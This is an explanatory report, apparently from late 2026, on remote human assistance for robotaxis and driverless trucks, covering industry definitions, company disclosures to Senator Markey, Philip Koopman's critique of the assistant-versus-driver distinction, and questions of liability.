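# Remote human help in driverless vehicles, and what autonomy percentages show

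## What "driverless" means and where people remain

A driverless vehicle is a car or truck that travels on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. Most in service are robotaxis, which passengers hail through an app, and a smaller number are freight trucks on highways. Onboard sensors, computers and software steer and brake the vehicle. People still help run these services, mostly out of sight. Many work in operations centres, sometimes in another country, and help when a vehicle encounters a situation it cannot handle.

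*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a crash study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, uses "driverless operation" to mean only that the vehicle has no human driver in it. The federal crash reports used in the study have a code for who was operating the vehicle. One value is "none", and another covers remote staff, whether they work the controls or only give advice. In the crashes studied, from 2021 to 2024, every vehicle coded "none" belonged to Waymo, and every vehicle with the remote code belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed. Yet Waymo had remote staff too. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) refers to an account of their work that the company published in 2024. The codes may therefore reflect how each company filled in the form as much as who was helping.

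### An ordinary trip

Suppose a passenger in Manhattan Beach, on the coast near Los Angeles, orders a car to Torrance, a few miles away. The operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet and leads the US market. The car pulls up with its driver's seat empty. What drives it is the *automated driving system*, the hardware and software on board. (Waymo's name for its own system is the Waymo Driver, which can lead a newcomer to imagine a person.)

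The system performs the *driving task*, which means steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road in real time. Choosing to go to Torrance and reminding the passenger to put on a seatbelt are not part of the driving task. Much of the argument about remote help is about whether a given piece of help is part of it.

This trip was not available until the end of October 2026, when Waymo extended its Los Angeles service down the coast to Torrance. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes the wider expansion market by market. An automated driving system works only within an *operating domain*, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather for which its makers designed it, so a good record inside the domain is weak evidence of how it would drive outside it. The map in the app shows customers part of this domain, though a company can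 make the mapped area smaller than the system requires. Other limits are not shown on any map. Through 2024, Waymo's driverless cars kept off freeways, as Teoh and colleagues note, so a passenger could cross Phoenix only on ordinary streets.

Halfway to Torrance, a double-parked delivery van blocks the lane. Usually the car steers around it. If it isn't clear how to get past, the car may stop and send a request to an operations centre, where a worker looks at the camera images and approves a route around the van. The car then drives that route itself. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit MITRE, uses a double-parked vehicle as one of its standard examples.

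An *edge case* is a rare or unusual situation that nobody built or trained the system to handle, such as a burst water main with a resident waving cars across a lawn. The double-parked van was an ordinary obstacle, since vans routinely double-park in cities. Either situation can lead a vehicle to request remote help.

If the car cannot continue, it should come to a *safe stop*, a stable stopped state that engineers call the "minimal risk condition". On a side street in Torrance, that might mean pulling in to the kerb. Elsewhere, stopping can be risky. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a truck at highway speed, which could cause a crash by stopping suddenly before anyone has answered the request.

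### Level 2 and Level 4

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). In a Level 2 car, the system steers and controls speed, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road the whole time and is still the driver. Tesla sells its customers a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). A Level 4 vehicle, as Teoh and colleagues summarize the standard, is entirely responsible for the driving task within set conditions, such as location and weather, and needs no human driver.

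When something goes wrong, the person at the wheel is the backup in a Level 2 car, while a Level 4 vehicle has to reach a safe stop without a human driver.

The levels describe what a system is designed to do, not who is sitting in the car. Companies often test Level 4 systems with a person at the wheel, so an occupied driver's seat does not make a car Level 2. An empty seat also does not show that a Level 4 label is accurate.

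### Where the people are

A *safety driver* sits inside the vehicle, ready to take over. Waymo begins this way in new markets. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) says the company will start by mapping streets and running tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. Some companies instead carry a monitor or observer, who may sit in the passenger seat and be able to do little more than stop the car. Having someone on board does not guarantee safety. A safety driver was in the seat of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, in one of the two crashes that Teoh and colleagues blame for shutting down whole programmes.

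An operations centre houses several jobs that outsiders often confuse. A *remote assistant* gives a vehicle information, approval or a suggested path. Rider support staff talk to passengers about a changed destination or a medical emergency, and at some companies they also talk to police officers beside the car. Other workers monitor the whole fleet on dashboards or handle the aftermath of a crash, which at Waymo is done by an Event Response Team that works only from the United States. In *remote driving*, a person outside the vehicle drives it. Companies and their critics dispute where assistance ends and driving begins.

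Waymo says its assistants answer requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. This matters for whether its cars meet the definition of *unsupervised operation*, which is driving while nobody, on board or remote, watches continuously and stands ready to prevent a crash. A car with an empty cabin would not qualify if someone in an office watched it constantly and was ready to stop it.

Finally, somebody has to be able to go to the car. A remote worker cannot change a tyre or shut a door that a passenger has left open. Rudin and colleagues stress that operations centres complement local teams rather than replace them, because recovery, maintenance and dealing with local officials all need people on the spot.

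### Why people left the cabin, and why some help remains

The most obvious motive for removing safety drivers is to save labour. A robotaxi with a safety driver needs as many staff on board as a taxi does, and filling one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes a little over four full-time workers. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Putting a safety driver in every car around the clock would take nearly 17,000 people now and 84,000 then. Those are upper bounds, because cars spend part of the day parked or charging, but the number of on-board staff would still grow in step with the fleet. The number of remote staff need not grow as fast. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles.

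The centres that Rudin and colleagues describe started with one remote operator per vehicle, in companies that were mainly doing research and testing. They gradually grew into round-the-clock organisations that serve paying customers, mostly by adding roles as needs arose. Many companies now run a few central facilities, while some keep one beside each deployment. Vehicle design has followed, and Tesla's two-door Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver would have no conventional way to take over.

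Rudin and colleagues contrast the remote worker with an airline pilot, who sits in the cockpit, has full awareness of the aircraft and can override its automation. Nobody in a driverless car can do the equivalent. The remote worker sees only what the sensors send and can act only through the inputs the automated driving system accepts. Until the worker has looked at the situation and understood it, the vehicle has to keep itself and its surroundings safe.

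Scale is one reason to doubt that better software could eliminate the need for remote help. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 39 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. By February 2026, Waymo was reporting more than four million miles a week, enough to match the 2024 total in about ten weeks. At that pace, an event that happens once in a million miles happens about four times a week, while a motorist who drives 12,500 miles a year would encounter it about once in eighty years.

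Developers learn from these events, and each situation they fix removes a source of requests. Rudin and colleagues allow that operations centres may matter less to safety as the systems improve. But each kind of rare event supplies few examples to learn from, and new cities bring new kinds of rare event. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars across 15 US cities that keep running into situations for which they have no prepared response. Fleet growth also adds to the workload. If a fleet becomes five times as large and each car drives as far as before, requests per mile must fall to a fifth to keep the workload the same.

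Some human help has little to do with driving skill. A passenger who falls ill needs a person to talk to, however well the car drives. Human help will probably become much rarer per mile, but it seems considerably less likely to disappear.

### Who runs driverless vehicles in late 2026

Waymo is far ahead in the United States. It has 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). The company reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The cars are spread unevenly across cities. Bloomberg estimated in September that San Francisco had more than 1,200, Los Angeles more than 900, Phoenix more than 500 and Denver a few dozen (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

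Waymo's public service runs with nobody in the driver's seat. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, from the state regulator's data, that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September and that its cars were empty for nearly half their miles. Alphabet's chief executive said in October that Waymo had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026).

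Tesla's service is smaller, and its status is harder to determine. It began robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with monitors on board. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced their removal there in early 2026, but outside tracking did not suggest that the whole Austin fleet was running without them until seven months later, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). By November, Tesla offered rides with no monitor in Austin, Dallas, Houston and Fort Worth in Texas, and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Its San Francisco Bay Area service started in 2025 with an employee in the driver's seat.

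At the start of September, Tesla announced one million "unsupervised" miles, up from 380,000 in late July. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, takes "unsupervised" to mean without a monitor in the vehicle, which does not rule out someone watching remotely. Three months later, Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether these include supervised driving. Kothari also cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles, which does not separate cars without a monitor from any that still carry one.

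The other operators are harder to assess. Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo publish few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires them to. Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in 2025 with a vehicle that has no driver's seat. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, lists Zoox with Waymo and Tesla among the companies now expanding.

In spring 2025, Aurora, which hauls freight, ran trucks between Dallas and Houston with no one in the cab. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer, because the truck maker Paccar asked it to. The observer was not supposed to drive, and Aurora continued to call the runs driverless.

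The main operators in China are Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go service. By 2025 all three had cars with nobody on board in parts of large Chinese cities. Pony.ai is now expanding abroad, and in August 2026 The Star reported that it and Uber plan to deploy 2,000 robotaxis in Europe.

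## Remote driving and remote assistance

Whether a remote worker who helps a vehicle is driving it depends partly on definitions, and the industry relies on two documents for them.

### The standard definitions

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that contains the six levels of automation, defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human, of information or advice" to a vehicle in driverless operation. The purpose is "to facilitate trip continuation when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage". (ADS is SAE's abbreviation for the automated driving system, and DDT, below, stands for the driving task.)

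Remote driving is "real-time performance of part or all of the DDT and/or DDT fallback" by a remote driver. The fallback is the response to a failure or to leaving the operating domain, and it usually ends in a safe stop.

In its notes under the definitions, SAE specifies that the system still performs the complete driving task during remote assistance, though the helper may give it revised goals. A remote driver performs or completes the job of detecting and responding to objects and events, and has authority to overrule the system on steering and speed. Picking the destination or the departure time counts as dispatching, even if the same worker does both jobs. SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because the literature uses it inconsistently.

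The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of companies that develop this technology, published a best practice in November 2023 to clear up the confusion between remote driving and remote assistance. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as "guidance, suggestions, or recommendations" from a remote location, "without direct control of the vehicle". Its formal definitions repeat SAE's almost word for word, as shown in an appendix by DGITM (2024), the French government's transport directorate. The consortium's more informative examples of assistance include confirming or changing a manoeuvre or planned path, identifying an unknown object for the system, and temporarily changing a driving policy or the zones where the vehicle may go.

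These examples do not fit neatly with SAE's definition of the driving task, which covers all the real-time *operational* and *tactical* functions of driving. Operational functions, such as steering to stay in a lane, take milliseconds, while tactical ones, such as choosing a lane or judging a gap in traffic, take seconds. SAE's list of subtasks includes recognising objects and planning manoeuvres, and DGITM's comparison of the two vocabularies places remote assistance among the tactical functions. Assistants therefore work on parts of the driving task, and the definitions exclude them from it only by distinguishing *supporting* a function from *performing* it.

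International regulators have struggled with the same distinction. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, from a United Nations working group on vehicle rules, records a proposal to delete a passage explaining that the group had not agreed on definitions. The new text would describe a system that needs support for tactical functions while still performing the entire driving task.

### Watching is a separate job

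Remote assistance starts with an event, normally a request from the vehicle, but remote monitoring needs no trigger. The consortium defines monitoring as "continual oversight of vehicle operation from beyond line of sight" and lists it separately from assistance and driving. In *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS*, a paper from Australia's National Transport Commission, monitoring can mean checking on the vehicle's condition, occupants and cargo.

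Watching a vehicle in order to step in is a different job from watching its battery gauge. SAE calls the first job "supervise", but reserves the term for drivers who use Level 1 or Level 2 features. The UK's standards body, BSI (2023), widened its definition of remote driving to include monitoring with a view to an immediate safety-critical intervention, and it excludes such interventions from remote assistance. That seems the better place to draw the line, because a safety driver who has not touched the wheel all morning has still been doing a safety job, and the same would be true if that person worked from an office.

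Zoox writes that its remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but also that its workers are not "in the loop" until a vehicle sends a request. Both can be true if monitoring means checking a vehicle's status, such as its battery charge. Tesla writes that its workers watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when internal software assigns them to it. Neither company describes a person who watches one car continuously, ready to brake.

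### What the companies allow

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked the companies what their remote workers are allowed to do. Seven replied over the next two months. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is Aurora's reply. The companies give these workers different job titles (specialist, agent, operator, "TeleGuidance tactician") and different powers.

| Company | What a remote worker may do | Can a worker drive the vehicle? | What the system does with the input |
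|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice when a truck sends a request, for example at an unusual road closure | No, by design | Acts on a suggestion only if and when it can do so safely |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve the vehicle's own proposals, where these go beyond its pre-approved behaviour | No, by design | Must validate each suggestion; can reject, adjust or delay it |
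| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan, suggest another path, or direct it to move or stop | No, by design | Checks the surroundings at the moment of execution; does not proceed if it detects a risk |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" in unusual or ambiguous situations | Workers "do not directly drive" | Overrides inputs that could create a safety risk |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, lock or unlock doors, reboot systems, change the destination | Yes, as a last resort: takeover at or below 2 mph, capped at 10 mph | Must grant access before a worker can drive; checks the connection and the vehicle's health before accepting commands |
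| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a US team could also move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph | No, according to Waymo | Uses or rejects advice; refuses path suggestions that are unsafe |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No | Determines whether and how to carry out the guidance |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that acknowledges remote driving. Its letter describes remote driving as a last resort, used to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. One passage allows a takeover at up to 2 mph, while another requires the car to be stationary. SAE's standard includes a similar case, in which a Level 4 delivery vehicle parks itself after a fault and a remote driver then brings it back to its yard. An occasional remote drive therefore does not disqualify a vehicle from Level 4. But SAE also states that remote driving is not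 driving automation, so any distance covered this way is human-driven.

Waymo's position is harder to classify. In its letter, Waymo denies that anyone can start driving one of its cars remotely, but it also describes a tool for a car that has stopped on a high-speed road, in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained worker could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of 17 February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

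Aurora, May Mobility and Motional say that remote driving is impossible by design, because their vehicles have no remote connection to the steering, brakes or accelerator. Aurora adds that this improves security, since an intruder could not take the controls either. The drawback is that if remote advice cannot get a vehicle moving again, it has to wait for someone to arrive. Motional keeps field staff for that purpose. Zoox also writes that its workers "cannot" drive its vehicles, while Nuro writes only that its workers do not do so "directly".

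These descriptions come from policy and legal departments, and none of the companies told Markey how often its workers intervene. Waymo's account has the most outside support. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its programme, including whether the work met the consortium's definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. The audit is decent evidence that Waymo's practice matches the definition, but it cannot show that the definition separates assistance from driving in the right place, since an industry consortium wrote it.

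None of the seven companies is Chinese, and the evidence on Chinese operators is second-hand. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, writes that remote workers at Baidu's Apollo Go and at WeRide can drive the vehicles. In its letter, Waymo also contrasts its approach with that of Chinese companies, though it is a competitor. Neither source gives a speed limit, the conditions for a takeover, or how often takeovers happen, so it would not be useful to include the Chinese companies in the same table.

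### Four cases near the line

In SAE International's example of remote assistance, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. An assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. But recognising objects is part of the driving task, and performing even part of that task in real time counts as remote driving.

Answering "yes, it's a bag" seems to count as remote assistance because the system still controls the movement and the assistant has no authority to overrule it. SAE also excludes from remote driving anyone who only creates conditions that the system senses or receives, such as a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that a stop sign should be ignored. The assistant's answer is a bit like that announcement, except that the car requested it and giving it is the assistant's job. The same kind of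 question can also carry higher stakes. If it concerns the colour of a traffic light, a wrong answer can send the car into crossing traffic.

Approving a plan can lift a restriction on what the car may do, although it looks safer because the car has already worked out the plan. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes a typical case from the consortium's document. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where the car may not normally drive. An assistant looks at the images and confirms that it may. This is plainly assistance under SAE's definition, but the car will not go onto the shoulder without the approval, and the designers presumably had a reason for the restriction. May Mobility's approvals also cover choices that take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour.

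When a remote assistant draws a path for the car, the human does much of the manoeuvre planning, which is another subtask of driving. In SAE's example, a car cannot find its way around unannounced roadworks, so a person gives it a new path. The system still controls the speed, steering and timing. Waymo cites a video in which one of its cars delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. A single video chosen by the company cannot show how reliably this works, but it does show the intended division of work, in which the assistant chooses the path and the system controls when the car takes it.

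The hardest case to classify is the nudge, where a worker commands a stopped car that is sticking out into a junction to roll forward a couple of metres. SAE gives a helpful example of a motorist who stands outside a car with a Level 2 parking feature and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. If a dog runs into the way, the motorist lets go and the car stops. SAE classes the motorist as a remote driver, even though the car does the steering, because the motorist is watching for obstacles.

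By that test, a nudge is assistance if the onboard system detects obstacles while the car rolls and can stop by itself, and remote driving if the worker has to detect them. The low speed makes no difference, because SAE's definition has no minimum speed. Tesla lists limits on speed and acceleration among its safeguards, but does not say who watches for obstacles during a nudge. Waymo writes that its system refuses unsafe path suggestions, but does not specify whether this covers the 2 mph tool.

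In all four cases the label depends on who controls the vehicle's motion, but whether anyone gets hurt may depend on whose judgement was wrong. Most of the dispute about remote assistants comes from treating these two questions as the same.

### The industry's argument

Put together from the companies' letters and the consortium's document, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The automated driving system executes every movement, including while an assistant is connected.
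2. The assistant supplies only information or advice, which the system checks against its own sensors and can reject.
3. If no answer comes, or the connection fails, the system can still reach a safe stop.
4. Therefore the system alone drives.
5. Therefore the assistant has no safety role.

The consortium comes close to stating step 5 outright, which few people do. Its document states that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT". AutoVision News agrees, saying that assistance keeps vehicles in service and that assistants are not supposed to notice danger and intervene. On this view, a request for help is a matter of cost and convenience, because if nobody answers, the car stays parked and a technician drives out to it.

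The first three premises are fairly plausible for most of the companies. Aurora requires its system to be designed so that safety does not suffer if a specialist never responds. The truck would then do something like pull off the freeway. Zoox similarly says that if delay leaves an assistant with an outdated picture, the vehicle should not act on guidance that conflicts with what its sensors now detect. Tesla's last-resort takeover is an obvious exception to the first premise, and Waymo's 2 mph tool may be another.

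Step 4 follows well enough if "drives" has SAE's meaning. Step 5 does not follow, because it needs the further premise that only whoever performs the driving task can affect safety. That premise is false, since a mechanic who fits the brakes badly affects safety without driving.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, has made the most sustained case against step 5. He was friendlier to the consortium's document when it was new, telling AutoVision News that it was "useful and timely" and that the vehicle kept full responsibility for safe operation. He now attacks the inference that the human therefore has no responsibility.

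Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, argues that "driver or assistant?" is the wrong question, and replaces it with six roles. People can perform each of them on site or remotely:

- An operator runs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering.
- A supervisor watches the automation and has to step in when something goes wrong, whether or not the vehicle sends a request.
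- A decider answers specific questions or approves specific plans when the system requests it.
- A responder handles an open-ended problem, such as a stuck vehicle or the aftermath of a crash.
- A person on standby stays alert and available to take up another role.
- A maintainer charges, cleans, checks and repairs the equipment.

A human is a supervisor if they are supposed to notice the problem, and a decider if the automation is supposed to notice it and send a request. Under this distinction, the industry's account is right that Waymo's assistants have a different job from a safety driver's. But it leaves out that a decider, who need not watch the road all day, still has to take reasonable care over each answer.

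Identifying the bag and approving use of the shoulder are decisions. Drawing a path out of an unfamiliar situation is closer to incident response, because the vehicle needs a person to work out what it should do next. A single nudge may also be part of a response, but a Tesla worker who steers a car at 10 mph is an operator.

Koopman's central claim is that safety can depend on a remote worker's answer. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco entered a junction against a red light after a wrong command from a remote worker. A moped rider with a green light, apparently reacting to the car, fell and slid. The two did not collide, and no injuries were reported. According to a description by US crash investigators, a remote worker's input also played a part in a later failure to stop for a school bus in Austin. Two events cannot show how common such errors are, but they are enough to refute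 the claim that such errors cannot matter.

The red-light case also exposes a weakness in premise 2. A system can check advice only against what it perceives, and it often asks for help because its perception is inadequate, so its ability to reject advice is likely to be weakest on the question it needed help with. If the assistant draws a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and hold back. But if the car asks for help because it cannot tell red from green, it has little to check the answer against. It might still detect a moped crossing in front of it and brake, which is valuable protection against some consequences of a bad answer but does not stop the car from accepting one.

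In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman uses a thought experiment to determine how far this makes the assistant a driver. A trolley steers itself along a fixed route, so the only driving left is to stop and go at traffic lights.

A hypothetical trolley starts with a driver on board who works two pedals. The company moves the driver to an office with a video feed, then replaces the pedals with buttons marked "stop" and "go". Next, software begins to handle most lights while the person watches and corrects it. The software is then changed to stop and display a prompt whenever its reading of the colour is uncertain. It becomes so reliable that the person stops watching and connects only to answer the prompt. Investigators later discover that the button press is just one of many inputs to a machine-learning system, although pressing "go" is practically certain to move the trolley.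 Finally, the company renames the job "remote assistant" and says that only the machine is driving, although the renaming changes nothing technical.

The experiment is a strong argument against the idea that a job title can remove responsibility, but a weaker argument that the worker remained a driver throughout. A worker who stops watching no longer has a duty to notice danger. Koopman avoids this problem by stipulating that the trolley switches back to a supervised mode for each prompt. He also stipulates that "go" practically guarantees movement, which the companies deny about their own vehicles. Data on how often a system rejects its assistants' advice, and whether it catches the dangerous mistakes, would be evidence on this point, but none of the seven letters gives a rejection rate.

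Koopman makes the same point about Waymo's testimony to a Senate committee in February 2026, in which a Waymo executive described the assistant's information as "just one additional input". He replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the same is true of an accelerator pedal in a modern car, since a computer combines its signal with others to set the torque at the wheels. This is a good reply, but his further suggestion, that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 during a session lasting a few tens of seconds, is weaker. That is because a Level 2 driver has to supervise the system and take over the entire driving task immediately if necessary, while an assistant who has been asked about a traffic light does not supervise the car and has no means of taking it over.

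### The reply, and where it leaves the argument

The companies give several answers, one of which is that requests for help are often precautionary. Waymo writes that its cars may send a request even when the system "can confidently proceed", and that the system resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. If so, the number of requests overstates how much the cars depend on people.

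Koopman finds the appeal to caution unconvincing. The person who answered the car's request played a part in the result if a different answer would have changed what the car did, and the request was pointless if no answer could have changed anything. The second claim is slightly too quick, since a company might collect answers as training data. But Waymo itself calls the practice "a helpful safety redundancy", which implies a safety role. The appeal to caution also fits poorly with SAE's definition, under which assistance is for situations the system *cannot* manage.

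A reader commenting on Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, also suggested that a remote worker may override a car's ordinary driving rules while its collision avoidance stays in force. If the worker wrongly says the path is clear, the car should still brake hard. Waymo similarly claims that assistants have no part in real-time collision avoidance. This is probably the best version of the industry's case. It implies that bad advice should usually end in a stop and not a crash, and that assistants matter much less to safety than drivers do. But assistants still affect safety, because braking hard in the middle of a junction after entering on red is dangerous.

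Defenders of remote assistance also compare it to jobs that people already accept. Miller likens it to air traffic control, and Aurora likens it to a trucking company's dispatcher. Waymo rejected Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatchers, saying that those dispatchers actively monitor flights. The air traffic comparison supports the industry's argument that remote assistants don't drive, since controllers don't fly the aircraft. But it undermines the argument that assistants have no role in safety, because controllers clearly have one.

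Some companies already screen and supervise their remote assistants as if the job affects safety. Aurora requires five years of driving history, and Waymo tests its agents for drugs and immediately decertifies those who make mistakes. In August, the consortium published a second best practice, AVSC (2026), on the training, qualification and human factors of remote assistants. Rudin and colleagues, who worked with industry partners, go further and advise companies to develop, test and operate remote assistance as a safety-critical element until there is enough evidence that it does not introduce safety risks. Companies would then have to prove the conclusion that step 5 assumed.

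The industry is mostly right that remote assistants are not drivers in SAE's sense, but wrong if it concludes that they have no safety role. Koopman wrote in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that assistance involving vehicle motion "probably should be called 'driving'". He has also written, at a different time, that asking whether someone is a driver or an assistant misses the point. The second position is stronger because it lets us ask what care an assistant owes without first broadening the definition of "driver".

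### Who answers for a mistake

SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal, and warns that words like "driver" and "operate" may mean something different in law. So even if a company's remote assistants are not drivers under J3016, someone may still be liable when one of them makes a mistake.

Koopman worries about which kind of lawsuit a victim can bring. If a taxi driver runs a red light, the victim can sue the driver for negligence and can also bring a claim against the employer. If a machine runs the light, the victim may have to bring a product liability case, which Koopman describes as more expensive, more difficult and more likely to fail. Calling the automated driving system the only driver shifts claims from negligence to product liability even when a person made the error, which he calls laundering human mistakes through a machine that no one can hold to account.

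State law can make the problem worse. Koopman reads Oklahoma's statute as making the automated driving system itself responsible for traffic violations, even though a computer is not a legal person and cannot pay anyone. He imagines a tired, untrained teenager in another country telling a robotaxi in Oklahoma that a pedestrian is only a shadow. If the car then killed the pedestrian, he argues, nobody would be responsible.

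That may overstate the gap. Negligence law also applies to people who aren't driving, and a court could decide that a remote assistant who tells cars when to go owes a duty of care to people in the cars' path. Koopman says that he is not a lawyer, and neither he nor the companies cite a ruling on the point. Still, a victim who has to establish a new legal principle to get compensation is worse off than one hit by a taxi with a human driver.

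About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The other six companies told Markey that all of their assistants are in the United States. An overseas worker may read a traffic light just as well, but would be harder to question or sue after a crash. Even Miller, who thinks the outrage over remote assistance is misplaced, accepts that working across borders complicates accountability.

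Koopman sets out two ways to close the gap. He would prefer to hold the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever its system is engaged, even if the system accepted bad advice. A system that cannot cope would have to hand over completely to a qualified human driver. The alternative, which he strongly opposes, is to hold remote assistants personally responsible. He fears this would create a "moral crumple zone", in which a human mainly serves to absorb the blame for a machine. An assistant with only a few seconds, a partial view and a queue of waiting cars would be easy to blame.

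Holding the manufacturer liable seems the better default. The manufacturer chose what the assistant sees and how the system responds to a wrong answer, and it can settle with the operating company afterwards without involving the victim. This default need not excuse an assistant who is drunk on duty, and Koopman wants negligent or reckless remote workers to be legally accountable. He also asks states to require a licence for the type of vehicle, training records, a specified place of work, and logs that identify who took part in each interaction.

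France already regulates remote assistance without calling it driving. Under an order of April 2021, only an authorised person with a licence for the vehicle's category may carry out "remote intervention", which DGITM matches with remote assistance. In the United States, some of the records that Koopman wants already exist. Aurora links every session to a worker's user ID, and May Mobility records its assistants' proposals in the vehicle's log, so these companies should be able to find out who gave the advice after a crash. None of the seven companies told Markey that it would accept liability for wrong advice.

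## How a vehicle asks for help and gets it

Whether a remote assistant's mistake can hurt anyone depends largely on what the vehicle does between requesting help and moving again. The delivery van that blocked the lane on the way to Torrance is a useful case to follow because it is ordinary.

### One request, step by step

As the car approaches, its sensors detect a stationary van, and the automated driving system has to predict whether the van will pull away and, if not, whether there is a way past. Suppose the only gap is in the oncoming lane, and the system has low confidence in that route. Rudin and colleagues recommend that a vehicle alert the operations centre as soon as it predicts that it will need help, which gives the worker longer to look. But in the aviation research they cite, very early warnings raised too many false alarms, while late warnings led to inefficient manoeuvres.

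The car slows and stops behind the van. Developers told Rudin and colleagues that, so far, vehicles request, receive and act on remote assistance only from a complete stop. In its letter to Markey, Motional also mentions very low speeds.

The request includes information for a person to assess. At Motional, this includes the context and the system's proposed plan. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) says the company's workers can see live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and can use a rewind function. Rewinding could help here, since slightly older video may show the van's driver getting out with a parcel. Zoox's workers can also listen to the street and see the vehicle's planned next move.

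At Waymo, software matches each request with a free worker certified for that type of question, who afterwards returns to a common pool. Rudin and colleagues also describe centres that assign each worker a fixed set of vehicles. A worker who has been following the car may already know about the van, while one from a pool starts with no knowledge of the street. But fixed sets can leave one worker with several requests while a colleague has none.

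The worker can approve the car's proposed route around the van or draw a different one. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 participants guide simulated vehicles through roadworks by dragging a path with the mouse, placing separate points, or choosing among paths the system offered. Each person handled 30 requests, with up to four arriving at once. Participants clearly preferred choosing among offered paths and found it the most usable method, though it scored lower on satisfaction. They resolved the fewest requests when dragging a path. The simulation left out network delay, so the results apply only to the interface.

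The street may have changed by the time the answer arrives, so the car checks the answer against what its sensors now detect. If a cyclist has come up beside the van, the car can wait and take the route once the cyclist has gone. May Mobility's software also blocks expired commands. Rudin and colleagues want the worker's screen to show clearly whether the vehicle is acting on the guidance or cannot do so safely. Otherwise, a worker might move on to the next request while the first car is still sitting behind the van.

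### Requests, answers and interventions

Some requests are precautionary. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a "confirmation check" first, a practice Waymo introduced out of caution during its early deployment. On the Saturday of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights, and requests came in faster than workers could answer them.

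A precautionary request has little downside when workers are free, because the system keeps working on the problem after sending it. The van may drive off, or a gap in the oncoming traffic may give the system a plan it has enough confidence in. The car then leaves without any human answer having affected its route. Waymo is describing such cases when it writes that its system resolves the "vast majority" of requests before a worker answers.

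That claim covers both cases where the software works out what to do and cases where the obstacle goes away. Only the first kind is good evidence of driving ability, and Waymo does not separate them. It also doesn't say how long the cars waited. A car that sat behind the van for fifteen seconds until the van left would have resolved its own request, even if it held up the traffic behind it.

So there are three different things to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet sends 1,000 requests in a day:

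- The system resolves 800 before anyone answers, which leaves 200 answered requests.
- In 50 of those 200, the worker confirms something that the car was about to do anyway.
- In another 10, the system refuses the advice.
- The remaining 140 answers change what a car does, so they are interventions.

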